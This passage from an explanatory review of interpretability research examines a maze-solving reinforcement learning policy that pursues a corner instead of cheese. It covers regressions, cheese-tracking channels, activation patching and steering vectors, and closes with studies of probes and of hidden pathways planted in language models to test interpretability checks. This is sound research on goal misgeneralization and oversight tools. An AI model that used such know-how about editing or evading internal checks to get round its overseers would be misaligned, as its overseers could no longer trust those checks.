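To guard against such artifacts, the team repeated the regression with many random subsets of the predictors and looked for coefficients that changed sign. According to the paper, the coefficients for the three chosen distances never did. But Peli and Alex report that the coefficient for the distance between the cheese and the corner changed sign a few times, though far less often than those for the predictors they rejected.

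The two accounts also differ in only one coefficient of a regression with all six useful predictors. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is +0.523 in the paper and −0.523 in the post. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the paper reports that this coefficient never changed sign, and it is negative in the other regressions.

The evidence that this distance matters is weak in any case. When Peli and Alex analysed another 10,000 runs, dropping this distance did not reduce accuracy. The paper also includes regressions, each based on about 550 mazes, for 13 policies trained with cheese blocks of different sizes. The coefficients for the other two distances were negative for every policy. For this distance, five of the 13 coefficients were within 0.05 of zero and one was positive.

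This matters because Turner had used shard theory to predict the effect. Before the project began, he proposed checking whether closeness in the picture affected the mouse's choice after accounting for the length of the walk. The paper's main text concludes that visual closeness activates cheese-seeking, but its appendix is more cautious, and Peli and Alex express low confidence. The post adds that Turner would no longer make it a headline result.

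### Changing one distance at a time

A regression can find an association without finding a cause. For example, the length of the walk could predict success even if it had no effect on the mouse's choice. Suppose the mouse always turns towards the cheese but has a 1% chance of getting permanently lost at each step. It will reach cheese 10 steps away 90% of the time and cheese 40 steps away 67% of the time.

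The team checked this by editing mazes by hand. In one pair, they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. They then read the probability of the first move towards the cheese directly from the network's output, so errors later in the walk could not affect the result. The longer path made the mouse far less likely to choose the cheese. Peli and Alex report that such edits worked reliably.

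Another pair of mazes in the blog post shows the effect of the corner. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour to get cheese near the corner. In the other, the cheese is further from the corner and the mouse will not make a two-square detour for it, although this cheese is closer to the path by either measure.

These comparisons support the idea that the length of the walk and the distance from the corner causally affect whether the policy seeks the cheese. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese were harder to make, and their results were mixed. The team chose the mazes by hand and did not report how many edits failed, so we can't tell from these examples how large the effects are in general. Moving walls also changes the image in unintended ways.

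Maze size may also affect success. A chart in the comments on the blog post plots success against the cheese's position relative to the corner. Success was perfect within the training block and fell as the cheese moved away, though not linearly. As the person who posted the chart points out, only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner. Some of the apparent effect of distance could therefore come from large mazes being harder. Placing the cheese at many squares in mazes of a single size would remove this doubt.

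### Widening the training region

The 5×5 policy was one of a series that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese in blocks of different sizes. The team obtained 15 of these policies, with blocks ranging from 1×1, where the cheese was always in the corner, to 15×15. The larger the block, the more often the policy found cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But the policies still used location as a stand-in for cheese until the block was quite large.

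The policies trained on 1×1 and 2×2 blocks did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5×5 squares. If the cheese and the corner had equally strong signals, the additive model would predict a stronger response than this from the 1×1 policy. The corner's signal was probably stronger, or the network combined the two signals in another way.

The 1×1 policy only needed to go to the corner. A larger block rewarded turning towards the cheese at the end of the journey, which apparently created a habit that also worked much further away. With the 5×5 block, the cheese appeared in at most 25 positions during training, but the mouse later found it in most mazes where it was somewhere else.

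Even the 15×15 policy sometimes missed the cheese. In the comments on Peli and Alex's post, Turner says he found a few recordings of this, and thinks the mouse went up and to the right. A 15×15 block covers all of any maze up to 15 squares wide, but only 36% of the squares in the largest mazes, so some of the misses may have involved cheese in positions that never occurred in training. Counting the misses inside and outside the block would show whether the corner still drew the mouse away from cheese in familiar positions.

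### A maze without walls

At a decision square, the cheese competes with the corner, so these results don't show whether distant cheese attracts the mouse only weakly or the corner attracts it more strongly. Another researcher later put the 5×5 policy in a maze with no inner walls and recorded which way the mouse would move from each square, first without cheese and then with cheese in various places.

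Without cheese, the mouse tended to move towards the top right only when it was near the edges or corners of the maze. In the middle, its moves had no clear direction. Adding cheese strongly changed its moves on nearby squares but hardly affected them on distant ones. Attraction to the top-right corner is therefore unlikely to explain why the mouse didn't head for distant cheese from the middle of the maze. A failure to detect the cheese doesn't explain it either, because probes could find the cheese in the network's activations even when the mouse was far from it.

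This suggests that the pull of the cheese itself fades with distance. However, the researcher judged the changes by eye from arrow plots and did not measure how far the pull extended. A maze without walls is also unlike any maze in training, which may have weakened both habits. Such a maze cannot show whether the mouse responds to the number of steps or to straight-line distance, because without walls the number of steps is always between 1 and 1.41 times the straight-line distance.

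### One objective or several influences?

Peli and Alex think a shard-like description fits this policy better than a fixed objective. They picture separate cheese-seeking and corner-seeking influences, each stronger in situations that resemble those where training reinforced it. An agent that placed fixed values on the cheese and the corner, and preferred to get them sooner, would consider only the number of steps to each, not the straight-line distance.

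The evidence about the distance between the decision square and the cheese is weak, so it adds little support to this argument. The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is much better supported, but Peli and Alex describe a fixed objective that might explain it. Suppose the agent gains value on every turn, more when it is closer to the corner, and extra value while it shares a square with the cheese. Suppose also that it doesn't know reaching the cheese ends the episode. It would then prefer cheese near the corner, where it could expect to keep collecting both kinds of value. Peli and Alex doubt that such a model would predict the policy's behaviour in detail, but say it deserves a fair test.

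They also suspect that the policy's priorities change as the mouse moves through a maze. If the only path to the cheese first leads away from it, a mouse that responded to visual closeness might start along the path, then turn back for the corner once the cheese was too far away in the picture to attract it. An agent with a consistent objective would have no reason to turn back, since each step along the path would shorten the walk to the cheese. The regression cannot test this because it includes only one choice per maze. An experimenter would have to place the mouse at successive squares along the path and record its preferred move at each.

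A commenter on the post objects that the policy is too simple to reveal much about more capable agents. The commenter expects the fixed-objective view to predict behaviour better as agents improve, and suggests trying DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings. They would bet at even odds that a large or medium version would find the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. Turner would be somewhat surprised by that result and very surprised by one above 99%.

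Turner replies that the network was strong enough for its task. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Mini retrained networks of the same design and found similar behaviour. But Turner adds that networks of this design can hardly represent an explicit search over paths. If he is right, the policy could not easily have become an optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe, so its failure to behave like one is weak evidence about networks that could become one.

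The commenter also proposes changing the training instead of the network. The cheese would appear on 25 fixed squares, as many as in the 5×5 corner block, but scattered across the maze. The commenter predicts that the policy would then nearly always find the cheese, wherever it was. Turner expects that many slight changes to training wouldn't alter the behaviour, but he agrees that this one has a good chance of producing something closer to a cheese-seeking shard that operates throughout the maze.

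Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but related evidence suggests that scattering the cheese would work at least partly. Agents in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment and in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner game relied far less on location once a small share of training levels had the coin or cheese away from its usual place. With scattered cheese, that share would be far higher.

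Turner and the commenter expect similar behaviour from this training, so success would not settle which description is right. It would show that the original habit's limits came from where the cheese was placed in training, not from the number of positions or the network's design. The test would have to use squares other than the 25, because a policy could earn full reward in training by learning to check only those squares.

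## Inside the maze-solving policy: cheese channels and steering

The mouse's cheese-seeking could come from one computation whose effect weakens with distance from the corner, or from many separate heuristics that each apply in a few kinds of location. If it comes from one computation, the same activations should influence cheese-seeking wherever the cheese is.

Mini and colleagues looked for such activations about halfway through the network, in a layer with 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid, so the layer has 32,768 activations (128 × 16 × 16). The grid covers the whole picture, and each position corresponds to a patch of maze about one and a half squares wide.

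### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Peli Grietzer looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They then checked the other channels by eye and counted 11 out of 128 that tracked the cheese.

Grietzer also set every activation in channel 55 to zero and looked at the effect in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and he saw no other change in its behaviour. So the network uses channel 55 but behaves almost the same without it, which makes sense if the other ten channels carry much the same information.

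At this depth, each activation depends only on the part of the picture around it, because each convolutional layer passes information only a short way. The layers that combine information from the whole picture come at the end. Channel 55 can therefore mark where the cheese is but can hardly reflect a long path through distant parts of the maze. The length of the walk to the cheese affects whether the mouse goes for it, so this effect probably enters later in the network. Distance from the corner could enter earlier if the channels responded more weakly to cheese in some places than in others. An experimenter could check this by placing cheese on every square in turn and measuring the peak activation.

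### Borrowing activations from another maze

A channel that tracks the cheese may have little effect on the mouse's moves, or may affect them by carrying other information, such as where the walls are. Mini and colleagues tested this with activation patching, replacing the 11 channels' activations in one maze with those from a second maze.

If the channels carry only the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from a second maze should leave the mouse's behaviour unchanged as long as the cheese is in the same place in both, even if the walls differ. If the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the mouse should act as if its own cheese had moved there.

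The team tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. Patching changed the mouse's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

Even a perfect position signal would not have produced 100% in the first condition. If the real and borrowed positions lie along the same branch, the same move leads to both. And if the mouse would ignore the cheese in either position, it will head for the corner. The 11% is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's position.

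Borrowed positions close to the top-right corner tended to attract the mouse. When the borrowed position was in the bottom right, the mouse went to the top right instead in most of the published examples. The mouse therefore responds to borrowed cheese much as it does to real cheese, more readily when it is near the corner.

#### A weaker result across whole mazes

The team also measured the effect of patching across 30 mazes. At every open square, they compared the probabilities of the mouse's possible moves before and after patching, then averaged the differences. As a control, they repeated this with 11 other channels chosen at random.

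| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese in the second maze added 0.38 percentage points to the effect of the cheese channels and nothing to the effect of the other channels. This supports the hypothesis, but about 70% of the change from patching the cheese channels occurred even when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Turner thought these figures were somewhat weaker than he would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

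The blog post by Mini and colleagues gives one reason why the figures may understate the case. The team may have picked channels that strongly influence behaviour in general, so any disturbance to them would have a larger effect. For example, patching channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere. For channel 52, which they picked at random, both figures were 0.06%.

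The other reason is that an average over all squares can hide a large change at an important one. Suppose a maze has 100 open squares, and patching moves 60 percentage points of probability from one move to another at the decision square but changes nothing elsewhere. The mouse will usually end up somewhere different, yet the average change is only 0.6 percentage points. A commenter suggested giving more weight to squares that the mouse is likely to visit.

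### Sending the mouse somewhere else

If the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, an experimenter should be able to redirect the mouse by editing that channel. Turner tried this by setting one activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, even though the other ten channels still marked its location. Despite these conflicting signals, the mouse generally still navigated competently.

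The team used a value of +5.5, while channel 55 normally reaches about 0.6 at the cheese. They chose it by hand, using one maze. They also tried replacing the whole channel with a single high peak at the target and a uniform value of about −0.2 everywhere else. This redirected the mouse about as well and slightly reduced its attraction to the real cheese. The peak therefore seems to matter much more than the pattern of negative values around it.

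The cheese channels did not all work the same way. Editing channel 88 had nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top right corner. Ulisse Mini also found evidence that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

#### Measuring how well it works

To measure how well an edit directs the mouse to a given square, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability. Let $p_1, \ldots, p_t$ be the probabilities that the mouse makes the correct move at each of the $t$ steps on the direct path from the start to that square. The normalized path probability is their geometric mean:

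$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_t\right)^{1/t}.$$

Suppose a square is three steps away and the mouse makes the correct moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability that it follows the whole path is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The normalized path probability is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. If the path were six steps long and repeated the same three probabilities, the chance of following it would fall to 0.13, but the normalized figure would still be about 0.71, so distance alone does not lower a square's score.

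The researchers removed the cheese from each maze, targeted every open square in turn and averaged the results. On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels raised the average to 0.695.

These averages describe single steps, not how often the mouse reached its target. If the mouse took each step of a ten-step path with a probability of 0.647, it would complete the path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time. With a probability of 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time, about twice as often. In practice, the probabilities vary a great deal from square to square, and the mouse can also reach its target after a wrong turn.

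The mouse was more likely to follow the path to a given square when the researchers placed real cheese there and left the network alone than when they used either edit. They concluded that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, but later layers may also respond less strongly to a single artificial peak because it is a crude copy of the pattern that real cheese produces in these channels. Replacing the 11 channels' activations with ones recorded from a maze with real cheese at the target would help to separate the two explanations.

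#### Places that are hard to target

The edits worked best when the target square was on or near the route from the start to the top right corner, but they made the mouse more likely to reach targets at any distance from that route. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, a team member guessed that editing about 11 activations would get the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time.

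The mouse has to turn away from the corner at some point to reach a square off the main route, so its attraction to the corner may explain part of this pattern. The cheese channels may also have less effect on the mouse's moves there. The researchers did not remove the attraction to the corner, so the measurements do not separate these two explanations.

After watching individual mazes, the team had the impression that the mouse was harder to redirect in small ones, but their later measurements showed that the average path probability fell as mazes got larger. These could both be true, because the mouse is already fairly likely to reach most squares in a small maze, so an edit can raise that probability less even though the final probability is high.

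### Subtracting the cheese

A steering vector can change the whole layer at once. To make the cheese vector for a maze, Mini and colleagues ran the network twice with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it. The vector is the difference between the two sets of activations:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = a_{\text{with cheese}} - a_{\text{without cheese}}.$$

They then added a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations at every step the mouse took:

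$$a' = a + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it.

While the mouse is at the start, subtraction restores exactly the activations the network would have without cheese, so the mouse must behave as if there were none. Once the mouse moves, the picture changes and the vector no longer matches exactly. But activations in this layer depend only on nearby parts of the picture, so while the mouse is far from the cheese, its movements should barely affect the activations around the cheese. Subtraction should then still remove most traces of the cheese, which makes the result less surprising than it may seem.

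When the team subtracted each maze's cheese vector, the median probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. To check that they were not just disrupting the network, the team also added random numbers of similar size to the activations. This made the mouse's moves incoherent, whereas subtracting the cheese vector mostly sent it towards the top right.

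#### Less motivation or less cheese?

The team first guessed that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often, especially in mazes where it usually ignored the cheese, but adding the vector had almost no effect.

Grietzer suggested instead that subtracting the vector stopped the network from detecting cheese at one particular place. Adding it would then make little difference, because the network could already detect the cheese there.

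This hypothesis predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in a similar position. A vector from one maze worked in a second maze with different walls and the cheese in the same place, but had no effect in another maze where the cheese was elsewhere. In general, a vector transferred only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

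Another prediction is that subtraction will make the mouse behave as if the cheese were hidden. Mini and colleagues compared the two conditions and found identical behaviour in some mazes but different behaviour in a few. They concluded that hiding the cheese is a good approximation to what subtraction does, though not a complete description. This conclusion and the two-square limit are based on inspecting individual mazes, so neither has a precise error rate.

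Turner then tried the method on the policies trained with other sizes of cheese block. He had given an 80% chance that it would clearly work on at least seven of these 14. It worked on all those that went out of their way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the 2×2 policy and less clean for the 14×14 one. The 1×1 policy never sought cheese, so there was nothing to remove. For the 6×6 policy, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze. That policy may not have been detecting the cheese at full strength, or its vector may have affected something besides detection.

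### The top-right vector

In March 2023, Turner looked for a second vector to test whether the cheese vector was a lucky exception. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more attracted to the top right when an open path led to the extreme corner of the picture. Turner added such a path to a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. The mouse was at the start in both mazes, and the cheese was in the same place.

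Adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top right corner, including in mazes where it had previously stopped short. In tests on 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found a strong effect at the decision square. But subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

The vector often worked in other mazes, though imperfectly. In one case, it seemed to make the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes. At 20 times the normal strength, the mouse's moves no longer made sense.

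Turner did not know why neither adding the cheese vector nor subtracting the top-right vector had an effect. One possibility is that both vectors represent facts about the maze. If the network already detects cheese, adding evidence of cheese would change little. If the maze has no path to the extreme corner, subtracting the top-right vector may have no evidence of one to remove. One could test this explanation by subtracting the top-right vector in mazes that have such a path. If the explanation is right, the mouse should become less attracted to the corner.

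The two vectors can work together. When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They had thought the two changes might interfere. The result suggests that this layer represents the cheese and the route to the corner separately enough for an experimenter to change one without disrupting the other, at least in the mazes they showed.

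### Is channel 55 a belief or a motive?

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's cheese-seeking motivation. A commenter on their blog post questioned whether it had anything to do with motivation, since it might simply encode the network's belief about where the cheese is. Changing that belief would redirect the mouse without changing its motive, just as a person who wants coffee will walk to the wrong shop if given the wrong address.

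Turner replied that he would count changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is as part of changing its cheese-seeking motivation. By motivation, he meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, which tracks the cheese when there is any. Channel 55 is part of that computation. He added that any motivation must consist of simpler operations that do not look like motives on their own, so an operation that only registers a position can still be part of one.

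The commenter agreed that motives must be built from simpler parts, but thought the distinction still mattered for control. A capable agent with complicated plans might respond unpredictably to a changed belief. Changing its values, if it has a separate part that represents them, might control its behaviour more reliably. Turner accepted this and said he was mainly interested in how training forms such motives.

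Grietzer spoke of motivation for a different reason. Several channels encode the cheese's position, but in his view each seems to start a computation that encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The contrast between channels 42 and 55 supports this view, but the team said they did not yet understand in depth how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

The experiments with the cheese vector favour the commenter's description. Subtracting the vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the vector does not work when the cheese is far from its original position. A change to the motive alone should weaken cheese-seeking wherever the cheese is. Turner's definition is broad enough to cover both cases, so the disagreement is partly about words. But hiding the cheese from the network does not measure how strongly cheese attracts the mouse.

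Another commenter proposed a way to find where the network stops interpreting the picture and begins planning its moves. Subtracting a cheese vector from the picture itself would erase the cheese, and subtraction should have the same effect in later layers while the network is still interpreting the picture. The boundary would be the layer where subtraction stops having this effect. Turner had tried subtraction in all the available layers and chose this one because its results looked interesting, but finding the boundary would require systematically comparing subtraction at each layer with hiding the cheese.

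### Where the corner takes over

A separate study of the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), examined the last convolutional layer, which comes after the layer with the cheese channels. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. The activations in channel 121 summed to 36.7 when the path led up and 1.9 when it led right. Across many random mazes, a high total usually went with cheese in the upward direction. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for cheese to the right.

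These channels matched the path to the cheese much better when the cheese was in the top right block, as in training. At decision squares where channel 73 had a total above 30, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, whether the cheese was in that block or elsewhere. These moves always led to the cheese when it was in the block, but when it was elsewhere, the 98% was made up of 33% that led to the cheese and 65% that led to the corner. The cheese's position may not account for the whole difference, because decision squares tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training block, and the study did not correct for this.

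To test whether channel 121 affected the mouse's moves, the experimenter set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse starts in the bottom left, so a strong push upwards is often unhelpful. Zeroing the channel raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%, helping in about 16% of mazes and hurting in about 4%. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse up even when the cheese is elsewhere.

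Together, the two studies suggest how a habit tied to its training contexts can use a general signal. Halfway through the network, the same few channels mark the cheese's position in mazes with many layouts, including positions where it never appeared in training. By the last convolutional layer, some channels favour a direction that leads to the cheese when the cheese is near the corner, but often leads to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The corner's influence therefore seems to enter at least partly between these layers, although neither study traced how they connect.

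Patching or editing the same channels can redirect the mouse in many mazes, which is evidence against a collection of wholly separate habits. The heuristic is still not general across cheese positions, because the signal has less influence on behaviour far from the route to the corner. Grietzer's idea that the habit has several gated versions also remains possible. An experimenter could test it by disabling each of the 11 channels in turn, with the cheese in different regions of mazes of the same size. If channel 42 mattered only for cheese near the corner while channel 55 mattered everywhere, the habit would have both a shared part and a part tied to its training context.

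## What reading and changing a network's internals can show

Disabling the cheese channels one at a time in different parts of the maze would test whether the same component produces cheese-seeking in different contexts. This kind of transfer bears directly on whether the heuristic is general, but most internal experiments don't test for it. A probe shows whether the activations contain some information, and patching activations or setting them to zero shows whether the network uses them to choose its actions. Both results are compatible with a heuristic tied to its training contexts, because a network might detect cheese everywhere but respond to it only near the corner, or use some channels near the corner and others elsewhere.

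### The transfer test

The experimenter first finds a component that drives cheese-seeking in one set of contexts, such as mazes with the cheese near the top right corner. The component might be a group of eleven channels, and the experimenter settles on it before looking at any other mazes. The experimenter then removes or patches it in held-out contexts, such as mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, and records what the mouse does at the decision square. Repeating this with randomly chosen components of equal size provides a control, because disabling any eleven channels might make the mouse worse at finding its way.

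Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese's location this often:

| | Cheese near the corner | Cheese elsewhere (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Network intact | 90% | 60% |
| Same mazes without the cheese | 10% | 20% |
| Cheese channels removed | 46% | 36% |
| Random channels removed | 86% | 56% |

In these imaginary figures, the presence of cheese adds 80 percentage points near the corner and 40 elsewhere. Near the corner, removing the cheese channels lowers the rate by 40 points more than removing random channels does. Elsewhere, the difference is 20 points. The habit is therefore weaker in the held-out mazes, but the same channels account for half of the cheese's effect in both places. If removing them elsewhere had lowered the rate no more than removing random channels, the mouse might have been using another part of the network there.

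The network might also have had a backup, as the other ten cheese channels seem to back up channel 55. Patching all eleven channels with activations from a maze where the cheese is somewhere else avoids part of this problem, because the network receives a false position instead of a missing one. Patching is also the better choice if the mouse ignores cheese in the held-out mazes, since there would be no cheese-seeking habit for removal to weaken.

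Mini and colleagues ran much of this test when they patched the cheese channels in many mazes and compared them with random channels. But they had found those channels using mazes with the cheese in various places, so they did not hold out any region of the maze as a separate context.

Held-out contexts can also differ from the original ones to varying degrees. *DiMaS* (2026) tests ways of steering robot policies in new starting positions, then on new tasks from the same collection, and finally on a different collection of tasks. For one policy, an edit that slowed the robot still had a significant effect on new tasks. In the hardest transfer to another collection, the average speed shifted in the intended direction, but the result did not meet the study's significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.032). Testing only new starting positions would have shown little about how broadly the edit works.

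### Presence without use

The study that put the mouse in a maze without inner walls is a clear example of information that is present in a network but has little effect on its behavior. It was a small project for a course on AI alignment. Distant cheese had hardly affected the mouse's moves, and the researcher wanted to know whether the network also represented the cheese's location only when it was nearby.

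The researcher trained probes on several layers to tell whether the maze contained cheese. The examples covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions, and half had no cheese. The probes were perfectly accurate in most layers, however far the mouse was from the cheese. Deeper in the network, a single activation may have been enough to tell whether there was cheese.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because only the mouse and the cheese vary in an empty maze, and a probe could probably detect the cheese in the picture itself, before the network had computed anything. The scores don't show whether the same probes would work in mazes with walls, but they do show that information about the cheese reaches most of the network, including layers where it could still affect the mouse's moves. Even so, distant cheese hardly affects those moves.

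The researcher also compared each layer's activations with and without cheese. As the mouse approached the cheese, the difference grew mainly in the later layers, and it was largest in the layer just before the network's estimate of future reward. This fits the earlier evidence that the limits on cheese-seeking arise after the cheese channels. But the researcher did not edit these layers, so the comparison can't show which differences affect the mouse's choice.

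A network with three internal activations makes the logic plain. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one that takes in a number $x$ and outputs the same number:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

A probe can read $x$ perfectly from $h_1$. But $h_1$ has a weight of zero in the output, so changing it does nothing.

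Trained networks show the same mismatch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a network that counts objects in images. In its last layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations had little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching the activations at those positions changed the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. A poor probe score therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores a set of activations.

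A probe's weights also don't reliably show which features, or recurring patterns in the activations, affect a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for truthfulness in a language model into such features. Disabling features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time. Disabling the features most closely aligned with the probe changed it only about a third as often.

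*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary regression probes read their target well but pointed in directions that didn't control the output properly. Probes fitted with a penalty on large weights mostly pointed in directions that did, provided the researchers chose the size of the penalty by testing interventions. In a transfer test, an experimenter could choose the penalty in the original contexts and then use the same probe unchanged in the new ones.

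### One set of channels for several targets

Another difficulty is that one component may be used for several objects, as in the Heist agent, which took the blue key first 93% of the time even without locks. The student who trained it placed each of the three keys and the gem in turn at the end of an arm in a T-shaped maze and replayed the same walk. In two later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects. Their average activations followed almost the same pattern for each object during the walk (the correlations averaged 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in the other), but at different levels.

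If the level marks the current target, shifting it should send the agent to a different target. The student tested this in the cross-shaped maze by adding the same number to every activation in one of these layers. An offset of +4.8 sent the agent to the green key 94% of the time, and an offset of −5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent still navigated competently. The best offset in this layer sent it to the gem only about 3% of the time, but an offset in the first layer did so 50% of the time.

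The student traced the effect to strongly negative activations over the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activations around it rose to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. A positive offset may therefore make the start of an episode look like a later stage, when the blue key is already gone. The student remained unsure why a negative offset leads to the red key.

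In a more direct experiment, the student set the activations over three arms of the cross to zero without changing the maze. The agent went to the remaining arm in every test. When the student shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever they contained. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior every time.

This is evidence of transfer across objects and their positions in one shape of maze. It doesn't show that the blue-key habit is general, because these channels seem to mark places worth visiting, whatever is there. If they were removed, the agent might ignore the blue key in every maze, but it would probably also ignore the other keys and the gem. A transfer test therefore needs to check that the agent still pursues other objects after the removal, which a comparison with random channels can't show.

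The student also cautions that the offsets push the network into states it doesn't normally enter. In related experiments on single channels, most successful edits used values well above 99.9% of those the network normally produces. Such edits may show what the weights can do rather than how the network usually picks a target. The zeroing experiment is stronger evidence because zero is within the normal range. Most of the results also come from a copy of the network saved at one point in training. Other copies also had the negative activations, but the details of particular channels changed.

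### Edits that work for the wrong reason

In the three-activation network, an edit can succeed through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Suppose the input is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and an experimenter patches in information from a run with an input of 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the activations to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5, as it should, because $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

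The experimenter could instead patch along a direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and not at all in $h_2$, but patching along this direction spreads the difference over both and adds 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is

$$0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5.$$

The edit looks just as successful, even though $h_1$ never affects the output and $h_2$ is zero for every real input. The patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

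Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other. The researchers used an optimization method to search one layer for a direction that seemed to carry the order of the two names. They then measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. On this scale, 0% is no change, and anything above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

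| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |

If the layer normally carried the order of the names, patching the whole layer should have worked as well. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared after removing a part that could do nothing by itself, like $h_1$ in the small network. The method did better on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Patching along a direction found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after removing a similar part. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject patching along directions, but they want further evidence that the network normally uses the direction.

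Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can also reject a correct explanation. In the three-activation network, $h_3$ obviously carries the input. But part of its direction cancels out in the output, and with that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8. The check would therefore count even $h_3$ as misleading. They also think that finding a direction that changes 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since they had obtained around 85% in other work.

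Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this second point. They argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that halves the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. This is a fair defence of their measure, but Wu and colleagues' example does show that losing much of an effect after trimming is not decisive. The example doesn't weaken the separate evidence from the failure of the whole-layer patch.

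#### Edits whose effects depend on context

Patching whole channels avoids arbitrary directions but can still produce unnatural combinations of activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that replacing some activations and leaving others alone will usually do this if the experimenter tries enough pairs of inputs. They also find that three common methods of intervention push activations outside their normal range. Often this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute.

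An edit that seems safe in one context can change behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A, B and C, with one number representing the context. After a patch meant to produce class A, the network outputs A when the context number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, the number would have to reach 1 for the network to output C. An experimenter running a transfer test on such a network could mistake this side effect of the patch for a context-bound mechanism. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting how far the interventions push activations from their normal range.

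However, distance from the normal range isn't a reliable warning sign. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but edits could activate them. Switching the pathways off showed which edits had relied on them. They scored each possible warning sign by how often it ranked a success that relied on a planted pathway above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task about pronouns, two standard measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading edits tended to be closer to the normal range than the genuine ones.

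In a better check, Liu and Chen held activations after the edit within the ranges they take when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual activations in the pathway left their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when each activation stayed within its range but the combination was unusual.

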